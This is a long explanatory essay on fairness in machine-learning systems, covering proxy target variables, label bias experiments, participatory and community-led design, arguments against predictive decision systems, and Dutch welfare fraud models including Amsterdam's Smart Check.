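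CarCorp wanted to keep the dealers as customers but had little to offer them in return for records of their decisions, so credit scores seemed a sensible substitute. US law stopped the company from getting people's exact scores without their consent, so it relied on approximate ranges from other firms. These ranges did not match. One firm might put a person between 476 and 525 and another between 451 and 500. With a single threshold of 500, the data scientist had far fewer ranges to reconcile.

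Cost narrowed the options further. The team tried free tax data for each postal area, which did not help. It considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell before buying whether the data would improve the model, and decided against it. By the end, a business analyst attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of low credit score apart, without mentioning the original question of what made a good lead.

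Passi and Barocas saw similar changes in other projects at CarCorp's parent company, but they did not measure whether any of them harmed minorities. Their evidence shows how a team can end up with a poor target without anyone deciding it is a good one. A check at the start of the project would have missed the poor target, because the team adopted it later.

They also give an example in which the data are accurate but the aim is the problem. Some US universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can then divide a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller awards for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and earn an extra $240,000 in fees over four years. Better measurement would not make this fairer to poor applicants, because the model already predicts what the university wants to know.

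### Missing people compared with wrong outcomes

Adding minorities to the data should help if data-first development harms them mainly by leaving them out, but it may achieve little if the main problem is what the system is trained to predict. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared these explanations by damaging datasets in controlled ways. They used five datasets of ordinary records and two of medical images, and trained every model ten times for each test.

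To create under-representation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some or all of that group's favourable recorded outcomes to unfavourable. They left the test data unaltered. For each group, they then calculated how often the model correctly predicted a favourable outcome for people who really had one, and subtracted the disadvantaged group's rate from the other group's. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

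| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Unaltered data | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable outcomes changed | All favourable outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low local crime, non-white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
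| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumours, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons. Changing a fifth of the favourable outcomes clearly widened it in four, and changing all of them did so in six. In six comparisons, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it with a fifth of the outcomes wrong. This result is much less certain, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

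Label bias did the most harm where other features revealed who belonged to the disadvantaged group. In the income data, the remaining features nearly revealed whether a person was married, so a model could learn to predict bad outcomes for unmarried people in particular. Where the features revealed less, as in the employment data, wrong labels for one group also lowered the model's predictions for the other, so the gap between the groups widened less.

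The experiment has several limits. Removing people from the data matters little if the same features predict the outcome in every group, because the model can learn the pattern from everyone else, but it matters much more if the pattern differs between groups, as it did when minority-language patients stopped visiting the clinic because they could not book. The changes to the outcomes were artificial and always went against the disadvantaged group. The "unaltered" data were also flawed, since the reoffending data depended on what the justice system had recorded.

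Ceccon and colleagues did not test face or speech recognition, where the evidence for collecting more varied data is strongest. The correct answer in those fields is usually clear, since people can agree on, for example, which words a speaker said. Records of who received care or was arrested, however, also reflect how institutions treated people. The results therefore give good reason to examine the target first in health care, hiring and policing, but not to stop recording a wider range of voices. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that when good data about a disadvantaged group are scarce, a team should reserve those data for testing instead of training.

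### Choosing a better target

One remedy is to write down the ideal target before looking at the data. For the clinic, this might be how much healthier a patient would be with a call than without one. No record contains this, but staff can compare the available records with the description. Missed appointments leave out people who could not book, uncollected prescriptions leave out people who never saw a doctor, and emergency visits leave out people who avoid hospitals. If the team later changes the target, as CarCorp's team did, it can compare the new target with the same description to see what the change has lost.

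Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what. In the health-care case, arrows would lead from both need and access to cost, and ethnicity could affect access. The diagram would show a team that people with low costs might be healthy or unable to get care. It would not show how large the effect was, and several different diagrams can fit the same data, so the team would still need experiments or subject experts.

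Another remedy is to train models on several proxies and compare whom they select, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Their models for three different targets performed similarly overall but selected very different shares of Black patients. Ceccon and colleagues also recommend looking for several targets, and combining statistical checks with knowledge of the field. Agreement between proxies is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. Total cost and the number of specialist appointments, for example, could agree closely because both depend on access to care.

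Coston's test, published in January 2026, looks for a particular warning sign. It asks whether a model predicts an outcome it is supposed to predict better than one it should not be predicting, such as race. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and an unacceptable one.
2. Using separate data, the evaluator converts the model's score into the best available probability for each outcome.
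3. For each person, the evaluator calculates a penalty for every prediction. One common penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
4. A statistical test then checks whether the penalties for the unacceptable outcome are larger by more than chance would explain.

A model passes if they are. Failure is inconclusive, because there may be too few people in the data to show a difference.

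Coston tried the test on a model that used admissions test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-average grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide information about race also failed.

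The result for race is weaker than it looks because 93% of the students in the data were white. A score that contained no information would be converted to a 93% chance of being white and about a 50% chance of above-average grades. For a white student, the penalties would be −ln(0.93) = 0.07 for race and −ln(0.5) = 0.69 for grades, so race would appear easier to predict. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to make the comparison fair, but this does not remove the effect. Another of Coston's measures gives better grounds for concern because it does not depend on how common each outcome is. The model ranked a random white student above a random non-white one 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-average first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time.

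Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The test did not show that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25, and it fell just short of showing that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than race. Even a clear pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because arrests can be a poor measure of crime. Coston advises developers whose model keeps failing despite plenty of data to return to the problem formulation instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

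### When every target is a proxy

Defenders of existing systems can reply that nobody can measure health, merit or criminality directly, so telling developers to avoid proxies would stop them from building anything. Passi and Barocas accept the premise and describe every translation of a goal into a prediction task as imperfect. They say they did not mean to blame CarCorp's team for failing to find a perfect one.

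But the health-care study shows that a better proxy may already be in the same records. The manufacturer could reduce the bias by 84% without collecting new data, but it first had to notice that cost did not match illness, and that the mismatch was larger for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues needed detailed health records to discover this, so an organisation that holds only insurance claims might not find the problem by itself.

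The reply is stronger when the better measure would be very expensive or does not exist. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites the view that for some traits "proxies will be the best we can do", and research suggesting that it may be impossible to estimate the true risk of offending. Random checks can help a tax office, but a court cannot release dangerous defendants at random to find out who would reoffend. An organisation without a better measure can still limit how it uses the prediction. A score that partly reflects where the police patrol could do less damage if a charity used it to offer people help than if a judge used it to keep them in jail.

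The health-care manufacturer also had a reasonable case for its target, because one purpose of the programme was to save money and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and can increase spending on routine care. Avoidable cost would therefore have suited even the financial aim better than total cost. Using it as the target raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1% to 21.0%. Predicting chronic conditions instead raised that share to 26.7%, but the selected patients accounted for a smaller share of the avoidable costs. Measurement cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat the sickest patients.

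## The case for giving affected people a say in what is built

The organisation that pays for a product usually decides its purpose, such as whether a care programme should save money or treat the sickest patients. Auditors who later check the product for bias normally take that decision as given. Advocates of participation want affected people to help decide what a product is for and whether anyone needs it, as well as to judge how well it works.

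Jansen Reventlow's *Why tech needs to focus on the needs of marginalized groups* argues that developers cannot "fix" a technology and then safely use it anywhere. Even a system that works perfectly can harm people if a government uses it to police a border. Jansen Reventlow wants developers to build with marginalised communities and around their needs. One example is a French app for recording police violence, which came from a collective led by relatives of a victim. A team that started from police records would probably not have thought of it.

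### Why ordinary user research can leave people out

*Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) argues for design led by marginalised communities. The book's chapter *Design Practices* explains how research on real users, which many companies would say they already do, can exclude people. As with a voice assistant's recordings, the company learns mostly about people whom its product already suits, so the next version suits them even better.

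Suppose the clinic interviews 20 randomly chosen patients about its reminder calls. If 5% of its patients speak a minority language, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the 20 does. The interviews would leave out anyone who never managed to book an appointment.

A larger study would include more of these patients, but averaging could still hide their answers. In *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part Two*, Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, recalls that more data and stronger statistics tended to pull designs away from the people who most depended on them, whom Treviranus calls "edge users". One was a blind mathematics student who struggled with bad translations of mathematical notation into synthetic speech. Hardly any customers would report that problem, but it was a barrier to her getting a doctorate.

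Some teams replace real users with personas, short descriptions of imaginary users that teams sometimes base on their own stereotypes. Costanza-Chock accepts that personas can keep a team focused, but found no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory products. Even designers who perfectly resembled their users would face commercial pressure to serve the most profitable group, because making one version is cheaper than making several.

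Translating a finished product may not help much either. One funder told Costanza-Chock's research project about an American tool that helped low-paid workers claim a tax credit. Many people used it in English, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions. The funder did not know whether the problem was publicity, culture or something else.

### Who decides, and when

Inclusive design starts with the people standard products don't work for. Microsoft's *Inclusive 101* describes a method in which designers find where a product excludes someone, learn how people have adapted, and look for a solution that also helps others. A device for someone with one arm could also help a person with an injured wrist or a parent holding a baby. Microsoft counts about 26,000 Americans who lose an arm or hand each year, but more than 20 million people with such a limitation when it includes temporary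 and situational ones.

This gives a company a commercial reason to design for a small group. That reason is less persuasive when the majority will never share the need, since few majority-language patients would benefit from a letter in Khmer. Microsoft presents its toolkit as an addition to a company's existing design process, so the company still decides what to make.

Treviranus wants edge users on the design team at every stage. People who cannot use the current design have little reason to defend it, and they may see possibilities that others miss. In the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One*, Treviranus adds that software can offer each person a different configuration instead of one design for everyone. Treviranus reports that designs made this way last longer and need fewer service calls, but bases this on the centre's experience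 and gives no figures.

Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian workplaces, where people feared that employers would use new technology to cut jobs and make work less skilled. A Norwegian project that began in the 1960s brought decisions about technology into collective bargaining. In a later project, UTOPIA, researchers, newspaper typographers and a graphic workers' union developed page-layout software together. Besides offering advice, the workers had a union to bargain for them.

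American companies often adopted participatory design without the bargaining that had been part of it. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues describe how large corporations used it in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office products and save time and money. Customers got better products, but the people who took part did not necessarily gain anything.

Design justice gives affected people the most control. In a project about gentrification, designers might interview landlords, developers and officials, but organisations that represent the people losing their homes would lead the work. Communities would also own the results.

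| Approach | Who sets the aim | When affected people take part | What might happen at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user research | The company | In interviews and tests | Staff and regular patients comment on the reminder calls |
| Microsoft's inclusive design | The company | From the start, as people to learn from | Designers ask patients who need interpreters how they cope, then redesign the calls |
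| Treviranus's inclusive design | The design team, with no fixed end point | At every stage, as team members | A patient who could not book helps to design a new booking system |
| Scandinavian participatory design | Employers and workers, through bargaining | At every stage, as future users | Receptionists negotiate how the clinic may use a model's scores |
| Design justice | Organisations of the people most affected | Before a project exists, then throughout | A local migrants' group chooses which problem to work on first |

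People who join the design process late can often change only the surface of a product. In 2016, after pressure from users, the dating app Tinder let people display more gender identities on their profiles. But Costanza-Chock points out that its search and matching settings still offered only men and women.

### Comparing ideas before building one

A team with only one idea tends to discuss how to improve it. Jung and colleagues cite research in which people rated a design more highly, and were slower to criticise it, when they saw it alone than when they saw several. They therefore recommend producing many ideas and comparing them before building anything. Some ideas may not need software. A user researcher in Costanza-Chock's project described an iPad self-assessment tool for elderly people that failed completely, while a brochure did much better.

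Jung and colleagues developed a way to compare ideas quickly through three "design experiments", which are attempts to learn by making and trying things, not controlled trials. First they collected methods for choosing between options from design, engineering and business. Then they turned these into workshop materials, which they refined through 13 formal pilot tests. Finally they tried the materials with 15 AI professionals in four teams. The procedure has four steps:

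1. A card for each idea states what the system would do, what it would infer and what data it would need. It also lists who would pay for the system, use it, run it and feel its effects.
2. Each team member answers 15 questions about the idea. One is how likely biases are to cause frequent errors for certain groups.
3. A facilitator shows everyone's ratings side by side, and the team discusses the disagreements.
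4. The team places the idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

Four teams compared six ideas for schools and universities. All of them rated two ideas as high-risk and low-benefit: automatic evaluation of teachers, and a system that would watch students' faces and movements for signs of cheating. They generally favoured a career adviser and a programming assistant. The teams quickly agreed about risks but argued about benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" They decided that the risk to teachers outweighed the evaluation system's possible profits, even though teachers would neither buy nor use it.

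This is evidence that different teams can reach similar judgements, but not that the judgements are right. The researchers had chosen ideas with a wide range of risks and drew on a database of AI incidents for the risky ones, so some agreement was likely. The study had no comparison group working without the materials, and nobody built the ideas. The teams were AI professionals, not the teachers and students whom the products would affect. They worried that the career adviser might repeat old biases about race, gender and class, but still mostly rated it low-risk. Students whom an adviser had steered away from university might have rated the risk higher.

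Good comparisons may also have little effect if somebody else makes the decision. The few participants who helped choose products in their own jobs said board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, high-risk ideas.

### Checking whether a system could work well enough

An idea can be attractive and still need a more accurate model than anyone can build from the available data. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, call this gap between required and achievable performance a mismatch, and propose that teams look for it before development starts. They analysed 774 cases, made up of 261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. From these they developed seven grids on which a team can place an idea. The three main grids compare:

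- the performance a team can expect with the minimum needed to be useful and avoid harm
- the expected gap in performance between groups with the importance of avoiding one
- the expected performance with how serious the errors would be

The other four help a team make these judgements. They cover the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect and will tolerate, and how easily people can find and correct those errors.

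Saxena and colleagues applied the grids to pairs of existing systems. In one pair, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, both systems use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A score above a set threshold leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Hello Baby uses its prediction to find families with newborns that might benefit from extra help, which the families can refuse.

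Poor and minority families are over-represented in the county's records, which also contain errors and outdated information. Saxena and colleagues judged that these records could not support the excellent performance the screening tool would need, because a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger. A mistake by Hello Baby might lead to an unnecessary offer of help, and families it misses can still use services open to everyone. By this assessment, the same flawed data were much less dangerous when used for a different purpose.

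Thomson Reuters first sold fraud detection to banks and shops, and later to public agencies. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until someone reviews it, but a person who loses a benefit payment may have nothing to live on. The public records used to make benefit decisions are also less reliable than a bank's transaction data.

The researchers applied the grids to many cases, but this did not test whether the grids work, because they rated the cases themselves and the systems' problems were already known. They did not ask teams to use the grids on new projects and then check whether the teams had predicted the problems correctly. Their outside feedback came from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, not from families like those in Allegheny County. A parent who fears losing a child may not see an offer from the county as harmless, which is a reason to involve such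 parents when a team judges how serious an error would be.

### Two projects that language communities lead

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. RNZ describes it as a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, and whose core aims include reviving the Māori language. The broadcaster wanted to transcribe its recordings automatically. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to build a transcription tool called kaituhi.nz, and later produced a synthetic Māori voice. Its seven-year, publicly funded Papa Reo project, which began in 2020, aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools.

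Te Hiku therefore also started partly from data it already had. But Te Hiku belonged to the communities whose language was in the recordings, and it chose the purpose itself. It also limits what others can do with such material. Conditions for one set of recordings, published by RNZ, forbid reuse beyond what the parties have agreed. They also require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

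Lee's post for the chip company Nvidia, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, reports that Te Hiku's model transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. If that figure counts words, the model gets about one word in twelve wrong. Scoop (2024) gave the same figure and called Te Hiku's tools the best in the world, but a 2024 figure cannot show how they compare with the latest general-purpose models. Large companies are also working on the language. *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (Te Ao Māori News, July 2026) reported that Google Maps would use a new speech model to pronounce Māori place names better.

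Comparisons of language models also depend on who writes the test. Steven, Mahelona and Jones, who work at Te Hiku, found spelling and grammar mistakes, poor pronunciation and culturally irrelevant content in popular language benchmarks. A model could score well on such a test and still speak Māori badly, so they made their own dataset.

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, operates on a much larger scale. The Masakhane African Languages Hub plans to build "community-driven" datasets for more than 50 languages, as well as models and trial applications. This would still leave out many people. Gwadabe and Taban estimate in *From Data to Impact* that about 50 major languages have nearly a billion speakers, while more than 2,000 others have few digital resources.

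Large foundations and technology companies provide some of the hub's money. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of almost $5 million over 40 months. The hub also runs the LINGUA Africa programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the programme received more than 800 applications, 85% of them from Africa, and chose 26. Applicants proposed the projects, but Microsoft thanks its partners for helping with the selection, so the funders had some influence over which aims received support.

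Masakhane and Te Hiku also treat data differently. According to fundsforNGOs, the Masakhane hub required grant holders in a call that closed in January 2026 to release their datasets and models under open licences. Open licences make it easier for anyone to build a product in a neglected language, including a large company that gives its speakers nothing in return. Te Hiku restricts the use of its recordings, which gives communities more control but means fewer developers can use them.

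No single product's accuracy would sum up Masakhane's work, and the 26 LINGUA Africa teams learned of their awards only in August 2026. But better tests are appearing. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* describes two new benchmarks for African languages, Sahara for text and Simba for speech. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports that the hub also planned to fund tests in everyday African settings.

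### Whether participation improves the results

Te Hiku shows that a community-led project can produce a useful tool for a minority language. It is harder to say how much of its success came from community leadership, because it also had public money, an unusual collection of recordings and a technical partner.

Recent research offers only limited support for giving affected people a say. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that involving frontline users can improve performance and reveal risks that developers have missed. But a frontline user may be a caseworker, whose interests can differ from a claimant's. *Participatory AI* (2025) uses five case studies to illustrate a framework rather than to measure the effects of participation.

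Costanza-Chock's project, #MoreThanCode, interviewed 109 people who work on technology for social causes and held 11 focus groups. Participants described many projects that failed because they began with a tool rather than a community's needs. These accounts suggest what can go wrong, but they come mostly from people who already believed in participation, and they don't show how often community-led projects fail.

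Better evidence would come from giving two teams the same brief and budget, including affected people in only one of them, and comparing the products' errors for each demographic group. Such comparisons are hard to find, so the evidence that participation can change a product's purpose is stronger than the evidence that it reduces errors for minorities.

### Token consultation and unpaid work

Some critics support participation but doubt that companies mean it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work can mean supplying training data without consent or pay, and consultation can mean attending one focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to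 build a model.

Treviranus describes people who are tired of acting as token representatives after designers have made the important decisions. Others may be unable to speak freely, such as workers in a design meeting with their managers. Even an organised group may have no power over the result. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, could advise against the city's fraud model but not stop it.

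Advocates reply that these are reasons to give participants more power. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues describe four levels for judging how much power participants have. At the lowest, a team asks people for their preferences. At the second, people discuss particular design choices. At the third, they help create the options, and at the highest, they control the whole process. A patient panel that can reject missed appointments as the clinic's target variable has much more influence than one that can only edit the reminder message.

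Participation also takes time, and often the designers and their employers receive most of the money and credit. The obvious remedy is to pay participants and give them a share in the result. UbuntuAI, an early-stage project, proposes a dataset of African artists' work that developers would license, with payments to the artists. Payment would not help everyone, since a parent with two jobs may have no time to join a design team even for a fair wage.

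### Who can speak for a group

A few participants cannot represent a whole community, whose members may disagree. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* notes that designers usually include small groups or community representatives, even though almost anybody might have a stake in a system that the public uses.

A small group is still likely to find common problems. If 30% of the clinic's minority-language patients cannot understand its booking line, five of these patients chosen at random have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of including at least one who cannot understand it. For a problem that affects only 5%, the chance falls to 23%. Treviranus instead looks for people who struggle with a design, which makes rare problems easier to find but gives little information about how common they are.

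One patient can show that a clinic's booking line does not work in Khmer, but cannot decide for all Khmer speakers whether the clinic should spend its money on interpreters or evening appointments. Costanza-Chock recommends working with community organisations whose leaders answer to their members. These leaders have a better claim to speak for others than a single patient does, though some people will not belong to an organisation or will disagree with its leaders.

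### Consulting people about a model with no fixed use

When a developer trains a general-purpose model, nobody knows all the products that will use it or whom they will affect. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that this limits how much communities can shape such a model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in a particular classroom, but may have little useful to say about whether a model should value respect above clarity. Corporate control further limits communities' influence, because companies have little incentive to share decisions with outsiders. Mihalcea and colleagues also warn that the desire to scale up can conflict with what a community wants.

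Suresh and colleagues reviewed several ways developers had sought outside opinions. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. Anthropic kept principles with high agreement and removed more controversial ones. A group making up 5% of the population would have about 50 people in such a sample. A principle that mattered only to them would need wide support from everyone else to be kept.

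Suresh and colleagues suggest adding a layer between the general-purpose model and the finished product. A charity, union or local government could run this layer for a field such as health care. Their hypothetical example is a tool that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, adapt a shared speech model, and decide which risks to audit. Each hospital could then concentrate on checks for its own patients, without collecting all the recordings itself.

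The shared model would still inherit faults from the general-purpose model. Patient groups could add recordings of a dialect far more easily than they could replace a tokeniser, though they could choose a different model. Patients and staff at each hospital would also decide whether they wanted the tool, and a patient could still ask the doctor to turn it off.

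## The case that some systems should not be built, and Amsterdam's welfare trial

Unlike a patient whose doctor uses a note-taking tool, a welfare applicant usually cannot ask the city to turn off its scoring system, and may need the money too badly to withdraw the application. Some critics think governments and companies should not build scoring systems for such decisions, however good the data and however many people they consult. Amsterdam was more hopeful and spent several years trying to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

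### The argument against predictive decisions

In a hypothetical example, an American state drops its minimum age for a driving licence. Anyone who passes a driving test can get a licence, unless a model predicts that they are too likely to cause an accident. The state expects fewer accidents and more licensed teenagers. But the model relies heavily on wealth and neighbourhood, so the state refuses more teenagers from poor areas, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. A teenager can appeal against a refusal but cannot find out what to dispute.

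This example comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The scheme is plainly a bad idea, and Wang and colleagues argue that courts, employers and public agencies already use systems with the same faults. They say people accept these systems because they are used to them. Their argument covers systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and decide how to treat them based on that prediction. It would apply to a college that admits the applicants with the best predicted grades, but not to one that trains a model to copy its admissions officers' past decisions.

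Predictive systems are attractive because the alternatives are flawed. Officials who write rules by hand often leave their goals vague, use crude categories and never test whether the rules work. Human judgement is slow, inconsistent and sometimes biased. Some economists also argue that many decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem this simple. They describe seven flaws that follow from how developers build predictive systems, and which a better design cannot easily remove:

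- A good prediction may not show what to do. A student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city, and extra teaching would not change that.
- The target variable may be a poor proxy, as the cost of care was for medical need.
- The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data. In some places that used one American pre-trial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts detained too many people.
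- Social outcomes are hard to predict. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.
- When an outcome is more common in one group than another, no realistic score can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness.
- Explanations and proper appeals are expensive, and use up much of the money that automation is supposed to save.
- People adapt to the score. One proposal would have allocated kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant, which gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance.

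Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight closely. The eight included COMPAS, the Allegheny screening tool and the health-care algorithm that predicted cost. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in every system. Some of this evidence came from similar systems or from their own reasoning, and for one life-insurance product all of it did. They chose systems with serious effects, wide use and good documentation, so the results do not show how common the flaws are elsewhere.

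Their conclusion is more moderate than the paper's title suggests. They want people to presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer has answered each objection. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system does harm. A developer has more to justify when the consequences are severe, when people have no alternative provider, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A government that predicts who might be cheating it therefore has much more to justify than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

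### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026, the human rights organisation Amnesty International went further, calling on states in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. The ban would apply whether a trained model or hand-written rules produced the risk score, and even if a person made the final decision. An accompanying statement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), adds that authorities should stop using and developing these systems until such laws exist.

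Risk profiling here means estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule, then choosing some of them for extra scrutiny. Amnesty counts welfare fraud detection as profiling, even though any fraud has already happened, because officials infer it from how similar people behaved. It contrasts this with credit card fraud detection, where a bank can compare a payment with the cardholder's own spending. A welfare office compares a household with what is normal across the population, so an unusual living arrangement may look suspicious.

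The ban would still allow checks of facts about an individual. For example, if a taxpayer and their employer report different incomes, the tax office could ask for documents. Amnesty would want the office to test whether these checks too affect marginalised groups more than others.

Amnesty argues that past records reflect unequal treatment, so profiles built on them will select marginalised people more often. Human rights law allows such a difference only if the state has a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty thinks the state should show that acting on a model's predictions reduces fraud or crime, not just that the model finds more offenders than random selection would. It found remarkably little published evidence of such reductions. Since the harm to people under suspicion can be severe, Amnesty concludes that the difference in treatment is disproportionate and therefore discriminatory.

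To support this, Amnesty International reviewed 133 academic publications, consulted nine experts and looked for research more favourable to prediction. A review of past failures gives good reason to demand evidence from governments, but it is weaker support for Amnesty's claim that adequate data for predicting fraud will never exist. Amnesty also thinks it is wrong to treat people as suspects because they resemble others who broke a rule, which a more accurate model would still do.

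### Three Dutch systems

The Netherlands has more experience with these systems than most countries. In 2013, its tax authority began using a model to find suspicious claims for childcare benefits. The model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk and came to focus on low-income households. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some parents had made minor mistakes and others none, but demands for repayment put families in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

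Bias in the model was only part of the problem. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), an essay by one of Wang's co-authors, counts the scandal among cases whose root cause was a lack of protections such as explanations and appeals. A model equally wrong about every nationality would have led officials to accuse a different mix of parents, who would have found it just as hard to clear their names. Narayanan calls fairness repairs in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the algorithm itself distracts from an institution that does not work.

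Another system, SyRI, let public bodies such as the tax authority, welfare agencies and municipalities combine their data to find possible fraud. The government kept SyRI's risk model secret, even from parliament. Six organisations, including a trade union and privacy groups, took the state to court. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. But the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) therefore conclude in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that one can infer little from the ruling about automated fraud detection in general.

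Rotterdam built a model that scored people who already received welfare, and eventually suspended it. A 2023 investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city's own evaluation had found it only slightly better than choosing people at random. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often. A defender of such systems could reasonably say that Rotterdam did not follow good practice, so its failure does not show what good practice could achieve.

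### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Until then, caseworkers had read each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive too much may later have to pay it back.

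The team trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating, which covers serious mistakes as well as fraud. The city admitted that its staff had used their own judgement in applying this label, so the records carried the risk of label bias that comes with past checks. By the definition in *Against Predictive Optimization*, Smart Check was closer to copying human judgement than to predicting the future, though most of the paper's seven objections could still apply to it.

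The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would then decide whether the application really needed investigation, another would investigate, and someone in a different department would make the final decision.

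The city sought a lot of outside advice. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out privacy and human rights assessments. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, told the journalists that a model built on historical investigations would pick up historical biases. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had flaws nobody could fix.

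The most sustained opposition came from the Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and people who represent them. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. At its request, staff reduced the number of features and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But the council also objected to the system's purpose, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

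That percentage matters because, when fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest applicants than fraudulent ones. If a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, then among 1,000 applications, 30 of them fraudulent, it will flag 24 fraudulent applicants and 97 honest ones. The city could answer that Smart Check looked for costly mistakes as well as fraud, so more than 3% of applications would be worth checking. Counting mistakes would raise the share of flags that are correct, but it also means investigating people who may only have misunderstood a form.

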